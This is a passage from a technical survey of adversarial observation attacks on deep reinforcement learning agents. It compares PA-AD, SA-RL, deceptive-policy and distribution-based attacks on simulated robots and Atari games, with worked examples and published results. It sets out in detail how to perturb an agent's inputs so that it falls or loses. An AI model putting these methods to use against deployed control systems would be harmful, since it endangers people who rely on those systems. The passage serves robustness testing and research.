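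Exploration also becomes easier. An untrained director outputs random targets, but the actor turns each one into a perturbation whose components combine to push the victim's action towards it. By the earlier estimate, such a perturbation can move one of Ant's torques about 11 times as far as one with random signs. In Sun and colleagues' learning curves for Ant, PA-AD lowers the victim's return considerably from the start of training, while SA-RL is initially no better than random noise.

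Unlike SA-RL, PA-AD requires the attacker to have the victim's weights. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides current attacks into gradient-based and reward-based methods. PA-AD is both, since its actor uses gradients and its director learns from rewards.

### Pressing a button and approaching a torque

For a victim that picks the most probable action from a finite list, the actor chooses ŝ in the ball to maximise a margin:

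π(â|ŝ) − max π(a|ŝ), with the maximum over all a ≠ â.

Suppose a policy gives "up" a probability of 0.5, "down" 0.3 and "stay" 0.2, and the target is "down". The margin is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. Once a perturbation makes the margin positive, the policy selects "down", and raising the margin further has no effect on the game.

Sun and colleagues mention that the actor can also maximise the target action's probability, using a cross-entropy loss. This loss can be lower for a perturbation that fails than for one that succeeds. If the target is "down", a perturbation that gives "down" 0.45 and "up" 0.50 has a lower loss than one that gives "down" 0.40 and "up" 0.35, but only the second makes the policy press "down".

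When actions are discrete, a target action can be easy to force. With ε = 0.005 and 100 steps of PGD, Sun and colleagues always made a DQN agent for Pong take a randomly chosen wrong action. The same attack made an image classifier of similar design output a randomly chosen wrong label only 15% of the time. Their explanation is that classifier training pushes the score of the correct label well above the others, whereas DQN training only fits the value of each action, so the values can lie close together.

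For a deterministic policy with continuous actions, the actor minimises a distance:

ŝ = argmin ‖π(s̃) − â‖, over all s̃ in B_ε(s).

The argmin-distance attack has no threshold to cross, so when the target action is out of reach, it usually still moves the victim's action, such as a torque, part of the way there. A victim that chooses among discrete actions, such as button presses, may instead keep its original action.

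The gradient of half the squared distance is P(ŝ)ᵀ(π(ŝ) − â), where P(ŝ) again holds the rates at which the torques change with the readings. Unlike MAD's gradient, which is always zero at the true observation, this one is generally nonzero there unless the target is the victim's current action. A targeted search can therefore start from the true observation without a random first step.

### Why naming an action is enough

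The director controls six numbers instead of 17, but in principle this does not weaken the attack. Suppose the strongest attack shows the victim the observation h(s) in state s, so the victim takes the action π(h(s)). That action is in the reachable set, so if the director chooses it as the target, the smallest possible distance is zero. The actor must then return an observation that produces exactly this action. This observation may differ from h(s), but the outcome is the same because the reward and the next state depend only on the true state and the torques.

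A director that does this in every state reproduces the strongest attack. No director can do more damage, because the actor only chooses perturbed states inside the perturbation ball. When the target action can't be reached, the victim takes the nearest reachable action, which any other attacker could also have caused.

Sun and colleagues prove this for tasks with finitely many states and actions, using a positive margin where the argument here uses zero distance. They present the continuous version as an extension and support it with experiments. The argument above doesn't depend on the number of states or actions, so extending the proof should need only technical conditions, such as the existence of a strongest attack. The more serious assumptions are that the actor always finds the global minimum and that training finds the best director. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that PA-AD is optimal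 as a formulation, but that deep reinforcement learning may not find the optimal solution.

Another of their theorems is that, when the victim samples from a list of actions, some strongest attack always pushes the action probabilities as far as they will go in some direction. This does not extend to torques. The proof relies on the expected return changing monotonically as two distributions are mixed in one state, and the return need not change monotonically with a torque. A knee torque of 0.5 might trip the robot where 0.4 and 0.6 would not, so the worst reachable action may lie inside the reachable set, not on its boundary. A director can choose such an action, but MAD always searches for the one furthest from the original action.

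### A worked example

A linear policy with two readings and two torques shows what the actor does. Let

π(s) = Ks, with K = [[2, 0], [1, 1]].

The hip torque is twice the first reading, and the knee torque is the sum of both readings. The true observation is s = (0, 0), so the original torques are (0, 0). The target â = (0, 0.2) raises the knee torque to 0.2 and keeps the hip torque at 0. Reaching it exactly would require raising the second reading by 0.2, but the ℓ∞ budget is only 0.1.

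The actor has to minimise

(2δ₁)² + (δ₁ + δ₂ − 0.2)².

Raising δ₂ helps up to its limit of 0.1. Raising δ₁ also increases the knee torque, but it moves the hip torque away from zero twice as fast. With δ₂ = 0.1, setting the derivative with respect to δ₁ to zero gives 10δ₁ = 0.2, so δ₁ = 0.02.

| Method | Perturbation | Torques | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0.200 |
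| One FGSM step, ℓ∞ | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.200 |
| Exact minimum, ℓ∞ | (0.02, 0.1) | (0.04, 0.12) | 0.089 |
| Exact minimum, ℓ2 | (0.017, 0.098) | (0.035, 0.116) | 0.091 |

FGSM brings the action no closer to the target than no attack would. At the true observation, the gradient of half the squared distance is (−0.2, −0.2), so FGSM raises both readings by the full 0.1. The gradient's first component soon changes sign, but FGSM doesn't recompute it. The knee torque ends up exactly on target, and the hip torque ends up 0.2 off.

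PGD with steps of 0.02 passes through (0.02, 0.02), (0.04, 0.04), (0.02, 0.06) and (0.04, 0.08) and reaches the exact minimum on the fifth step, partly because the step size happens to fit. Sign steps of a fixed size generally end up moving back and forth around the minimum.

In ℓ2, the perturbation must satisfy (KᵀK + mI)δ = Kᵀâ, where I is the identity matrix and m, about 0.85 here, is the number that makes the length of δ exactly 0.1. The minimum is slightly worse than under ℓ∞ because the ℓ2 ball of the same radius is smaller.

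### Why the worst action is a poor target

An attacker with a critic might skip the director and always aim at the action with the lowest value. Suppose that in the same example

Q(a) = 0.2a₁ − a₂,

where a₁ is the hip torque, a₂ is the knee torque, and both lie between −1 and 1. The worst action is (−1, 1), with a value of −1.2. It is far out of reach, so the actor returns the nearest reachable action. That comes from the perturbation (−0.1, 0.1), which produces the torques (−0.2, 0) and a value of −0.04.

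The attacker could have done four times as much damage with the perturbation (0.1, 0.1), which produces the torques (0.2, 0.2) and a value of −0.16, the lowest in the reachable set. Those torques are further from the worst action, (−1, 1), than the ones the attack selects, at a distance of 1.44 compared with 1.28. Distance gives both torques equal weight, but the knee torque affects the value five times as much as the hip torque. Aiming at the worst action therefore moves the hip a long way in the harmful direction at the expense of harmful movement in the knee.

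So a good target depends on what the attacker can reach from the current state. If the critic were accurate, the attacker could minimise Q over the ball without any target, as Pattanaik and colleagues proposed. But that critic would have to predict returns under continued attack, and the attacker doesn't start with one.

Sun and colleagues give a small example of how minimising the ordinary Q can fail. As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose one route is worth 10 without an attack and 0 under attack, and another is worth 8 without an attack and 7 under attack. An attacker who minimises the ordinary Q pushes the victim onto the second route, because 8 is less than 10, and the victim gets 7. The strongest attacker leaves the victim on the first route and attacks it there, so the victim gets 0. A director can learn to do this because its rewards come from episodes in which the attack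 never stops.

The attacker could also plan the targets with a learned model of the physics, like the one Weng and colleagues used. The planner has to account for the actor, or it will produce sequences of torques that the attacker cannot make the victim follow.

### What a one-step actor can and cannot do

Sun and colleagues use a single FGSM step as the actor in their main experiments, although the example shows that one step can leave the victim's action far from the target. The attack can still be strong, because the director learns from the torques the victim actually produces.

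At the true observation, the gradient is Pᵀ(π(s) − â), and FGSM uses only its signs. Moving the target closer or further away along the same line from π(s) makes no difference, so the target serves only as a direction. If the director names a target in the direction that lowers Q fastest, â = π(s) − t∇_a Q for some positive t, the actor's perturbation is

−ε · sign(Pᵀ∇_a Q).

That is the best ℓ∞ perturbation when the policy and Q are both roughly linear over the ball. In the example, Q falls fastest in the direction (−0.2, 1), and one FGSM step towards that target gives the optimal torques (0.2, 0.2). A director paired with this actor should therefore learn useful directions, even if the victim's torques seldom end up near the target.

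A one-step actor also has fewer perturbations to choose from. For a locally linear policy with 17 readings and 6 torques, it can select at most 13,770 of the 131,072 corners of the ball. These include the best corner for any linear Q. But if the worst action is inside the reachable set, a full-sized step will usually overshoot it. The actor also can't leave the observation unchanged when the original action already suits the attacker, unless the gradient is zero, which is rare.

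More steps would fix the overshoot but not the local minima. For a linear policy, the squared distance is convex in the perturbation, so any local minimum is global. This need not hold for a neural network. For example, the small network described earlier maps one reading x between −1 and 1 to the torques (x, |x|). If the target is (−0.2, 1), the best choice is x = −0.6, at a distance of 0.57. A gradient search that starts from any positive x and does not overshoot stops at x = 0.4, at a distance of 0.85.

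The same network can make learning harder for the director even if the actor is perfect. The nearest reachable action is close to (0.5, 0.5) for a target of (0.01, 1), but close to (−0.5, 0.5) for a target of (−0.01, 1). A tiny change in the director's output therefore reverses one of the torques.

### Results on undefended agents

Sun and colleagues attacked the same four PPO agents that Zhang and colleagues had used to test SA-RL, with the same ℓ∞ budgets. The table gives average returns over 50 episodes, with the standard deviation across episodes for the two learned attacks. The PA-AD figures are for the strongest of 50 trained attackers.

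| Task | ε | No attack | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 794 | 636 ± 9 | 160 ± 136 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,472 | 1,336 | 1,086 ± 516 | 804 ± 130 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 489 | −660 ± 218 | −356 ± 307 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 268 | −872 ± 436 | −2,580 ± 872 |

PA-AD did the most damage on three tasks. The largest gain was on Ant, where the shorter output helps most because Ant has the most readings. The number of readings can't fully explain the results, because PA-AD also did much better on Hopper, which has only 11.

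On HalfCheetah, SA-RL was stronger than PA-AD. The difference of about 300 is nearly six times its standard error, so chance variation between episodes doesn't explain it. SA-RL could not have beaten the strongest possible attack, so either PA-AD's actor or its director was suboptimal. The abstract's claim that PA-AD "universally outperforms" earlier attacks is therefore wrong, though the main text qualifies it with "in most cases". The SA-RL figures match those Zhang and colleagues had published, which came from a search over 100 to 200 attackers for each victim. SA-RL therefore had at least twice as many attempts as PA-AD, which may have helped it on HalfCheetah and makes PA-AD's advantage on the other tasks more impressive.

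PA-AD also trained somewhat faster. Sun and colleagues report these average times on one type of graphics card:

| Task | Training steps | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2 million | 1.92 hours | 1.46 hours |
| HalfCheetah | 2 million | 1.76 hours | 1.40 hours |
| Ant | 5 million | 4.88 hours | 3.76 hours |

The reduction is between a fifth and a quarter on every task. It would shrink or disappear with a PGD actor, which computes many gradients at each time step.

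For anyone testing a robot, the more useful difference is how often training succeeds. On Walker2d, Sun and colleagues trained both SA-RL and PA-AD attackers with 216 combinations of learning rates and other settings. Most SA-RL attackers did almost no damage, leaving the victim with a return between 4,000 and 4,500, and only one lowered it to between 1,000 and 2,000. About 10% of the PA-AD attackers lowered the return to between 500 and 1,000, and another 10% to between 1,000 and 2,000.

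A tester who tried ten of these settings at random would have about a 5% chance of including the one successful SA-RL setting, and so would probably conclude that the robot was safe. With PA-AD, the tester would have about a 90% chance of getting at least one return below 2,000. But roughly four in five PA-AD attackers failed to get the return below 2,000, so a single failed PA-AD run is also weak evidence of robustness.

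The gap was wider in video games. On RoadRunner, with ε = 0.0005, PA-AD cut a DQN agent's average score from 46,278 to 0. The best earlier attack cut it to 5,765, and SA-RL only to 43,615. SA-RL had to learn a separate change for every pixel and made almost no progress in the same number of training steps.

PA-AD can also be stronger than SA-RL when observations are low-dimensional. In Mountain Car, where the observation has two numbers, SA-RL lowered a DQN agent's return to −128, while PA-AD lowered it to −199.45, close to the minimum of −200. Sun and colleagues point out that rewards are sparse in this task, so random exploration gives an attacker little information about which perturbations do harm. In Cart-pole, the two methods ended up equally strong, but PA-AD reached that strength sooner.

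### Which objective produced the robot results?

The robot results may not have come from an argmin-distance attack. Sun and colleagues state in the main text that they used the deterministic version of PA-AD, but in an appendix they vary a parameter λ on Ant and Walker2d. The deterministic objective has no λ. The parameter belongs to the objective for stochastic victims, where it weighs the direction of the policy change against its size.

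With λ = 1, the appendix gives −2,580 ± 872 for Ant and 804 ± 130 for Walker2d, exactly the figures in the main results. Both tables probably report the same runs, with the objective meant for stochastic victims applied to the torque vector.

Sun and colleagues' explanation of PA-AD's fast start on Ant also fits this. They attribute it to the actor always pushing the policy as far as possible from the original, which describes the stochastic objective. This alone is weak evidence, because a one-step FGSM actor aiming at a target also takes a full-sized step from the start. For the video games, by contrast, the appendix's average scores with λ = 1 (−19 for Pong and 15 for Boxing) differ from the main DQN results (−21 and 19), as one would expect if the main DQN runs used the deterministic objective and the appendix runs did not.

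A labelling mistake in the appendix is also possible. Sun and colleagues have published their code and trained weights, and the *PA-AD* release from Furong Huang's lab at UMD includes the PPO attackers and victims. The actor's loss function in the code for the robot tasks would show which objective they used, provided that version of the code produced the published tables.

If it was the stochastic one, the table still shows that splitting the attack between a director and an actor works well on robots, but it doesn't directly test minimising the distance to a target action. The difference may be small in practice, since a one-step actor uses a target as a direction anyway. The choice of λ also had little effect. For λ between 0.2 and 5, the return stayed between −2,597 and −2,239 on Ant and between 795 and 954 on Walker2d.

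### Copying a whole deceptive policy

Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, take their targets from a complete policy that they train in advance. Their attack has two stages. They first train a "deceptive policy" π⁻ on the same task with the reward's sign reversed, so that it learns to do as badly as possible. During the attack, they use PGD at each step to find the observation in the ball that minimises

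KL( π(·|ŝ) ‖ π⁻(·|s) ).

The deceptive policy sees the true state s, and the victim sees ŝ. For two Gaussian policies whose covariances don't depend on the observation, the divergence is, up to a constant,

½ (μ(ŝ) − μ⁻(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ⁻(s)),

where μ⁻ is the deceptive policy's mean and Σ is its covariance. Their attack is then an argmin-distance attack on the victim's mean action, with μ⁻(s) as the target and more weight on the torques to which the deceptive policy adds little noise.

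A grid example in the paper illustrates why a target helps. In one cell, the victim's preferred move towards a reward is also the next move on the worst possible route. An attack that always pushes the victim away from its preferred action prevents that move and so keeps the victim off the worst route. With a target policy, the attacker can let the victim make the move and interfere later.

The deceptive policy depends only on the task, so an attacker can train it without the victim and reuse it for other victims and budgets. But its training doesn't restrict its actions, so it may choose torques that no permitted observation could make the victim produce. The nearest reachable torques may do little harm, as in the example with (−1, 1). The policy also learns mainly from the states it visits, which may be quite different from those of a robot that is still walking forwards.

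Qiaoben and colleagues call their assumption optimistic because they estimate future returns as if the attacked victim behaved like the deceptive policy. They call earlier attacks pessimistic because those assume the victim will behave normally. Russo and Proutiere's result implies that the correct estimate uses the victim's behaviour under attack, which lies somewhere between normal behaviour and the deceptive policy. The optimistic assumption should work better with a large budget and the pessimistic one with a small budget.

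They also prove an upper limit on the victim's return, which depends on how closely the attacked victim copies the deceptive policy π⁻. One term contains β₁, the largest value of |π(a|ŝ)/π⁻(a|s) − 1| over all states and actions. For a finite set of actions, β₁ can be small. For two Gaussian policies with the same covariance but different means, the ratio of densities grows without limit far from the means, so β₁ is infinite. The theorem therefore gives no useful limit for robots unless the attacker can match π⁻ exactly, and the evidence for the method on continuous tasks comes from experiments.

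The next table shows the results of those experiments, again with ℓ∞ budgets and averages over 50 episodes. Qiaoben and colleagues trained five deceptive policies and used the one with the median reward.

| Task | ε | No attack | MAD | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | Deceptive policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,861 | 1,648 | 413 | −493 | −841 |
| Hopper | 0.07 | 3,290 | 1,869 | 2,808 | 637 | 112 |
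| Walker2d | 0.15 | 4,491 | 902 | 1,299 | 880 | −30 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,102 | 1,799 | 339 | −658 | −315 |

The deceptive policy was the strongest attack on every task except HalfCheetah, where SA-RL was again the strongest. Some of the competing attacks look weaker than they should. Robust Sarsa left Hopper with a return of 2,808, although Zhang and colleagues had reduced it to 794 with almost the same budget. On Walker2d, SA-RL did little more damage with ε = 0.15 than Zhang and colleagues had reported for 0.05, so the attacker may not have been properly trained for the larger budget. The return of −30 on Walker2d can't be compared with PA-AD's 804 because it also comes from the larger budget.

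The budgets do match on Ant and HalfCheetah, and the victims come from the same set of published agents. On Ant, PA-AD's return of −2,580 is far below the −841 achieved by copying a deceptive policy, which fits the argument that the choice of target should account for what the attack can reach. On HalfCheetah, the two returns are about equal, at −356 and −315.

Qiaoben and colleagues report that the deceptive policies needed very little training, with 1,000 steps for each robot task and a million for each video game. If these are simulator steps, 1,000 would be only one full-length episode, which seems too little to learn to run backwards, so the figure may refer to network updates.

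### Choosing a behaviour instead of a low return

All of these attackers use a target action to lower the victim's return. An attacker may instead want the victim to do something specific. Lee and colleagues, for example, changed a robot's motor commands to drive it to a different place. *RAT* (Bai and colleagues, 2025) trains an adversary to make the victim follow a chosen behaviour. It also adjusts how heavily different states count in the replay buffer, the store of past experience used for training, to improve control over the victim's behaviour.

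Bai and colleagues report that RAT was better than existing attacks at producing specific behaviours in simulated robot tasks. They also used it to guide Decision Transformers towards behaviour that matched human preferences. These agents predict their next action from a sequence of earlier states, actions and returns. Return is a poor measure of such an attack's success, because a robot that walks competently to the wrong place may keep most of its reward for walking. A test that measures only the drop in return could therefore miss the attack.

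## Why stochastic policies give the attacker a harder problem, 2021 to 2026

An attacker can aim for a single target action against a deterministic policy, but can only influence the distribution from which a stochastic policy randomly samples its action. Sun and colleagues wrote a separate version of PA-AD for stochastic policies. It suits policies with discrete actions, because the distribution is then a short list of probabilities. A distribution over continuous actions such as torques can't be listed this way, and the substitutes for the list work well only under certain conditions.

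### Moving the probabilities in an exact direction

In this version of PA-AD, the director names a direction â instead of an action. The direction has one number for each action, and the numbers add up to zero because probabilities always add up to one. With the actions "up", "down" and "stay", the direction (−1, 1, 0) moves probability from "up" to "down" and leaves "stay" alone. The actor then solves

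maximise ‖π(·|s̃) − π(·|s)‖ over s̃ in B_ε(s),

subject to (π(·|s̃) − π(·|s))ᵀ â = ‖π(·|s̃) − π(·|s)‖ ‖â‖.

The left side of the constraint never exceeds the right, and the two are equal only if the probabilities move exactly in direction â or don't move at all. For example, if â shifts probability from the first action to the second, the attacker may move from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) but not to (0.4, 0.39, 0.21). The constraint comes from the theorem mentioned earlier, that at least one strongest attack moves the probabilities as far as possible in some direction. If the director finds that direction in every state, the attack is optimal.

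However, the attacker controls the observation and can't set the probabilities directly. Take a policy with one reading x, whose true value is 0, and three actions with probabilities

(0.4 + x, 0.3 + x², 0.3 − x − x²).

Let the budget be 0.2. The perturbation changes the probabilities by (x, x², −x − x²), so each value of x moves them in a different direction.

- If the director names (1, 0.1, −1.1), only x = 0 and x = 0.1 satisfy the constraint. The midpoint, 0.05, does not, so the feasible set is not convex. A gradient search can't get from one point to the other without breaking the constraint.
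- If the director names (1, 0, −1), only x = 0 satisfies it. The attacker has to show the victim the true observation, although x = 0.2 would move the probabilities almost in the desired direction.

For about 19 in 20 directions in this example, the attacker can only give the victim the true observation. An untrained director that picks directions at random would therefore rarely affect the victim and would learn very little from its rewards.

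The constraint is easier to satisfy when the observation has more readings. For m actions, following an exact direction imposes m − 2 equations on the observation. A Pong policy with six actions gives four equations in 28,224 unknowns, so the attacker can usually follow any direction for at least a short distance. However, the solutions lie on a curved surface, so ordinary gradient steps drift off it.

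### Relaxing the constraint

Sun and colleagues therefore replace the constraint with a reward for moving in roughly the right direction. Their actor maximises

‖π(·|s̃) − π(·|s)‖ + λ · cos(π(·|s̃) − π(·|s), â),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the actual change and the desired one. The original constraint requires a cosine of exactly 1. In the example with direction (1, 0, −1) and λ = 1, the actor now picks x = 0.2, with a cosine of 0.99.

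The relaxation introduces a trade-off. Suppose one perturbation moves the probabilities a distance of 0.5 at right angles to â, and another moves them only 0.05 but exactly along â. With λ = 0.2, the actor picks the sideways move, which scores 0.5 against 0.25. With λ = 1, it picks the small accurate one, which scores 1.05. (The objective also has no gradient at the true observation, where the angle is undefined, so the search has to start slightly away from it.)

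In practice λ made little difference. These are the average scores of the Atari agents on which Sun and colleagues varied it:

| λ | Pong | Boxing |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 21 | 96 |
| 0.2 | −19 | 16 |
| 0.4 | −18 | 17 |
| 0.6 | −20 | 19 |
| 0.8 | −19 | 14 |
| 1 | −19 | 15 |
| 2 | −20 | 21 |
| 5 | −20 | 19 |

The standard deviations are 1 or 2 points for Pong and 12 to 15 for Boxing, with no trend in either column. But the scores without an attack match those of the DQN agents in the main results, which always choose the action with the highest value. If they are the same agents, the experiment used the stochastic objective on victims that don't act stochastically.

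The main experiments do include agents that draw their actions at random. Sun and colleagues trained them with advantage actor-critic (A2C), which produces a probability for each button, and had them sample during the tests. PA-AD was the strongest attack on all six games they tried. Five of those games also have DQN results:

| Game | DQN: ε | DQN: no attack | DQN: PA-AD | A2C: ε | A2C: no attack | A2C: PA-AD |
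|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | −21 | 0.0005 | 20 | −13 |
| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 0 | 0.002 | 34,367 | 2,773 |
| Alien | 0.00075 | 1,623 | 256 | 0.001 | 1,615 | 507 |
| Tutankham | 0.00075 | 227 | 0 | 0.001 | 258 | 71 |
| Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 2,304 | 0.005 | 1,752 | 4 |

The sampling agents kept a larger share of their score on every game except Seaquest, even though the attacker had a larger budget. On Seaquest, the attacker had ten times the budget. These results are consistent with random actions weakening the attack, since a small shift in probabilities only changes how often the agent presses a button. But the difference could equally come from DQN training, which tends to leave the values of different buttons close together.

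Sun and colleagues also argue that the relaxation weakens the attack only slightly, because the relaxed attack found an optimal or nearly optimal attacker in three small examples. Two of these are poor tests. One is a toy problem with two states, in which the attacker changes the probabilities directly within a disc, so every direction is available. Another is Cart-pole, where the agent has only two actions, so the attacker can only raise or lower the probability of the first action relative to the second, and the cosine is always 1 or −1. The third example is Mountain Car, where the victim was a DQN agent. They argue more convincingly that, in a large task, the director's difficulty in learning probably weakens the attack more than the relaxation does.

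### Two targets for a Gaussian policy

A policy for the walking robot assigns a density to every possible torque vector, so the attacker has no finite list of probabilities to push in a chosen direction. Sun and colleagues call their original formulation impractical in this setting and propose two replacements for it when the policy is Gaussian, both of which go back to specifying a target action.

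One is to match the mean. The actor uses the objective it would use for a deterministic victim, with the mean μ(s̃) in place of the action:

minimise ‖μ(s̃) − â‖ over s̃ in B_ε(s).

They justify this by saying that the mean is the most likely action. The mean has the highest probability density, but the sampled torques are seldom very close to it. With six torques and noise of standard deviation 0.1 on each, the sampled vector typically lies about 0.24 from the mean.

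For greater accuracy, they propose making the whole distribution resemble a narrow one centred on the target:

minimise KL( π(·|s̃) ‖ N(â, σ²I) ) over s̃ in B_ε(s).

The attacker sets σ, the standard deviation of the target distribution, in advance. For n torques, and writing μ and Σ for the victim's mean and covariance at s̃, the divergence is

½ [ n log σ² − log|Σ| + (tr Σ + ‖μ − â‖²)/σ² − n ].

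If the covariance doesn't depend on the observation, only ‖μ − â‖² varies in this formula. Minimising the divergence is then the same as matching the mean, whatever the value of σ. Zhang and colleagues' PPO agents have this kind of covariance.

The argument for having the director specify an action also applies to such victims. The mean determines the whole distribution, so a director that specifies the right mean in every state reproduces the strongest attack. The noise limits what that attack can achieve, but it can also worsen the policy's performance when there is no attack. Suppose a robot trips when its knee torque is between 0.45 and 0.55, and its normal torque is 0.4. A deterministic robot never trips without an attack and always trips if the attacker can shift the torque to 0.5. If the policy adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the robot trips 24% of the time without an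 attack and 38% of the time when the attacker moves the mean to 0.5.

### When the noise depends on the observation

Some policies add more noise in some states than in others. The attacker can then change the covariance of the action distribution as well as its mean, but the perturbation that changes one the most may not be the best for changing the other.

In the formula, tr Σ + ‖μ − â‖² is the average squared distance between the sampled torques and the target â. This term dominates when σ is small, so the attacker mainly tries to bring the sampled torques close to â on average. When σ is larger, the term −log|Σ| matters more and favours noisier distributions.

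Take a single torque with target â = 1, and suppose the attacker can reach two distributions, one wide and one narrow.

| Reachable distribution | Distance from mean to target | Average squared distance | KL for σ = 0.1 | KL for σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide: mean 0.8, standard deviation 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 17.7 | 0.21 |
| Narrow: mean 0.5, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.26 | 12.5 | 1.93 |

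An attacker who matches the mean chooses the wide distribution. An attacker who minimises the KL divergence with σ = 0.1 chooses the narrow one, even though its mean is further from the target. This second attacker switches to the wide distribution at about σ = 0.2 and still chooses it at σ = 1.

Which distribution does more harm depends on the torque at which the robot falls. If it falls when the torque exceeds 0.9, the wide distribution makes it fall 43% of the time and the narrow one almost never. If it falls when the torque exceeds 0.3, the wide distribution makes it fall 80% of the time and the narrow one 98%. A director could learn from its rewards which targets lead to falls, but it can only produce distributions that the actor chooses in response to some target.

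A target with fixed σ limits which distributions the director can get the actor to return. If two reachable distributions have the same mean, their means are equally far from the mean of any target, so the actor always returns the one whose noise fits σ better. Suppose both have mean 0.5, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.6. With σ = 0.1, no target makes the actor return the wide one, even if the robot falls only when the action is above 0.9, which the narrow one almost never produces. With σ = 0.6, no target makes it return the narrow one. The target also has equal noise in every direction, so the director can't specify more noise at the knee than at the hip. Matching only the mean is no better, because it ignores the noise and chooses between the two distributions arbitrarily.

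The remedy would be for the director to output a standard deviation for each torque as well as a mean. For Walker2d that would be 12 numbers, still fewer than the 17 readings. If the attacker could reach the specified distribution, the smallest divergence would be zero, and a perfect actor would reproduce that distribution exactly. The PA-AD attack would then be optimal in principle for any victim whose torques have independent Gaussian noise.

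Sun and colleagues did not test the KL version. Their robots took deterministic actions during the attacks, so its extra accuracy would not have helped. Qiaoben and colleagues minimised a divergence of the same form, with a deceptive policy as the target. But their victims seem to have had a fixed covariance, in which case their results only show how well matching a mean works.

### Target actions against PPO and TD3

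Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, attacked stochastic policies trained with PPO and deterministic policies trained with TD3 on five simulated robots. One of their attacks adapts Lin and colleagues' enchanting attack to torques. The attacker plans a sequence of actions, takes the first as the target, and searches the norm ball for the observation that brings the policy's output closest to it. For a PPO policy, this amounts to matching the policy's mean action to the target.

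The other three attacks are one that minimises a critic's Q, one trained by reinforcement learning as in SA-RL, and MAD. Xiong and colleagues perturb the observation only when a value estimate falls below a threshold, which they tuned to get a strong attack with few perturbations. The table's returns without an attack are estimated from the returns with the paper's defence switched on and the share of the original return that the defence preserved.

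| Robot and ε | Victim | No attack | MAD | Lowest Q | Learned attacker | Target action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | TD3 | 3,600 | 390 | 960 | 267 | 1,629 |
| | PPO | 3,200 | 271 | 700 | 247 | 217 |
| Walker2d, 0.1 | TD3 | 4,700 | 751 | 478 | 187 | 762 |
| | PPO | 4,000 | 241 | 3,510 | −38 | 1,582 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | TD3 | 9,800 | 1,770 | 1,603 | 1,017 | 1,802 |
| | PPO | 8,000 | 1,072 | 1,665 | 833 | 274 |
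| Ant, 0.15 | TD3 | 5,800 | 603 | −46 | −893 | 522 |
| | PPO | 5,700 | −351 | −157 | 558 | 196 |
| Humanoid, 0.15 | TD3 | 5,500 | 431 | 454 | 585 | 420 |
| | PPO | 4,600 | 531 | 406 | 415 | 396 |

The strongest attack removed about nine-tenths of the return or more in every row, so these PPO policies were no safer than the deterministic ones. The target-action attack was the strongest against three of the five PPO policies, but against only one of the TD3 policies. On Walker2d with PPO, it did much less damage than the learned attacker, probably because the attacker could not make the policy take some of the planned actions.

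The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of randomness, because PPO and TD3 are different training methods and each row covers a single policy. Xiong and colleagues also don't state whether the PPO policies sampled their actions during the tests. If the policies used the mean action instead, all ten victims were deterministic.

### Single draws and whole distributions

An attacker who wants to push a stochastic policy away from its usual behaviour could draw one action for the perturbed observation and one for the true observation, then follow the gradient of their squared difference. But noise in the draws can point the gradient the wrong way. Suppose the perturbation has raised the mean torque by 0.02, and the policy's noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. A single draw for the perturbed observation then falls below the original mean 42% of the time, and the gradient pushes the torque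 back down. Averaging 100 draws reduces this to 2%, but each step then requires 100 draws.

Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*, avoid drawing actions altogether. Their attack, Distribution-Aware Projected Gradient Descent (DAPGD), uses PGD to maximise the Bhattacharyya distance between the policy's distributions for the true and the perturbed observation:

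D_B = −log ∫ √( π(a|s̃) π(a|s) ) da.

The integral measures how much the distributions overlap. It is 1 if they are identical, which gives a distance of zero, and approaches 0 as they separate. The search starts from a tiny random perturbation.

Duan and colleagues tested the attack on simulated racing cars in Safety Gymnasium, a collection of tasks in which the agent must also avoid hazards. The policy controls speed and steering. In Goal the car drives to a target, in Circle it follows a circular path, and in Button it presses buttons. They trained the agents with TRPO for ten million steps and attacked them with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. The seven attacks they compared with theirs all come from image classification. For each iterative attack, the table gives the lower of the average rewards after 50 and 100 iterations.

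| Attack | Goal | Circle | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.04 | 42.14 | 9.15 |
| FGSM | 23.06 | 40.89 | 7.48 |
| DI²-FGSM (random image transformations) | 20.81 | 39.85 | 7.41 |
| MI-FGSM (momentum) | 20.93 | 40.08 | 7.16 |
| NI-FGSM (Nesterov momentum) | 23.63 | 37.19 | 7.14 |
| PGD | 22.96 | 40.89 | 6.97 |
| EOTPGD (gradients averaged over random draws) | 20.98 | 40.24 | 6.78 |
| TPGD (KL divergence between outputs) | 20.34 | 33.75 | 6.55 |
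| DAPGD | 19.97 | 33.35 | 5.38 |

DAPGD was the strongest attack on every task. Duan and colleagues report that it lowered the reward by 18.67% more on average than the best competing attack. Most of that average comes from Button, where the figure was 44.7%, compared with 6.5% on Goal and 4.8% on Circle. Results on Button also varied a lot, by ±0.31 for DAPGD and ±0.82 for TPGD. On Goal, the difference between the two attacks is smaller than the variation in either.

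They also attacked agents that had trained further under PGD attacks, and report an advantage of 25.38%. One can reproduce this number by measuring each attack's damage relative to the reward under a 50-step PGD attack, rather than the reward without any attack. DAPGD lowered average reward by 1.2 more than the best competing attack on Goal, 0.1 more on Circle and 0.3 more on Button. All these experiments measure only reward, so they don't show whether the attacks made the cars hit hazards.

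### How new is the Bhattacharyya attack?

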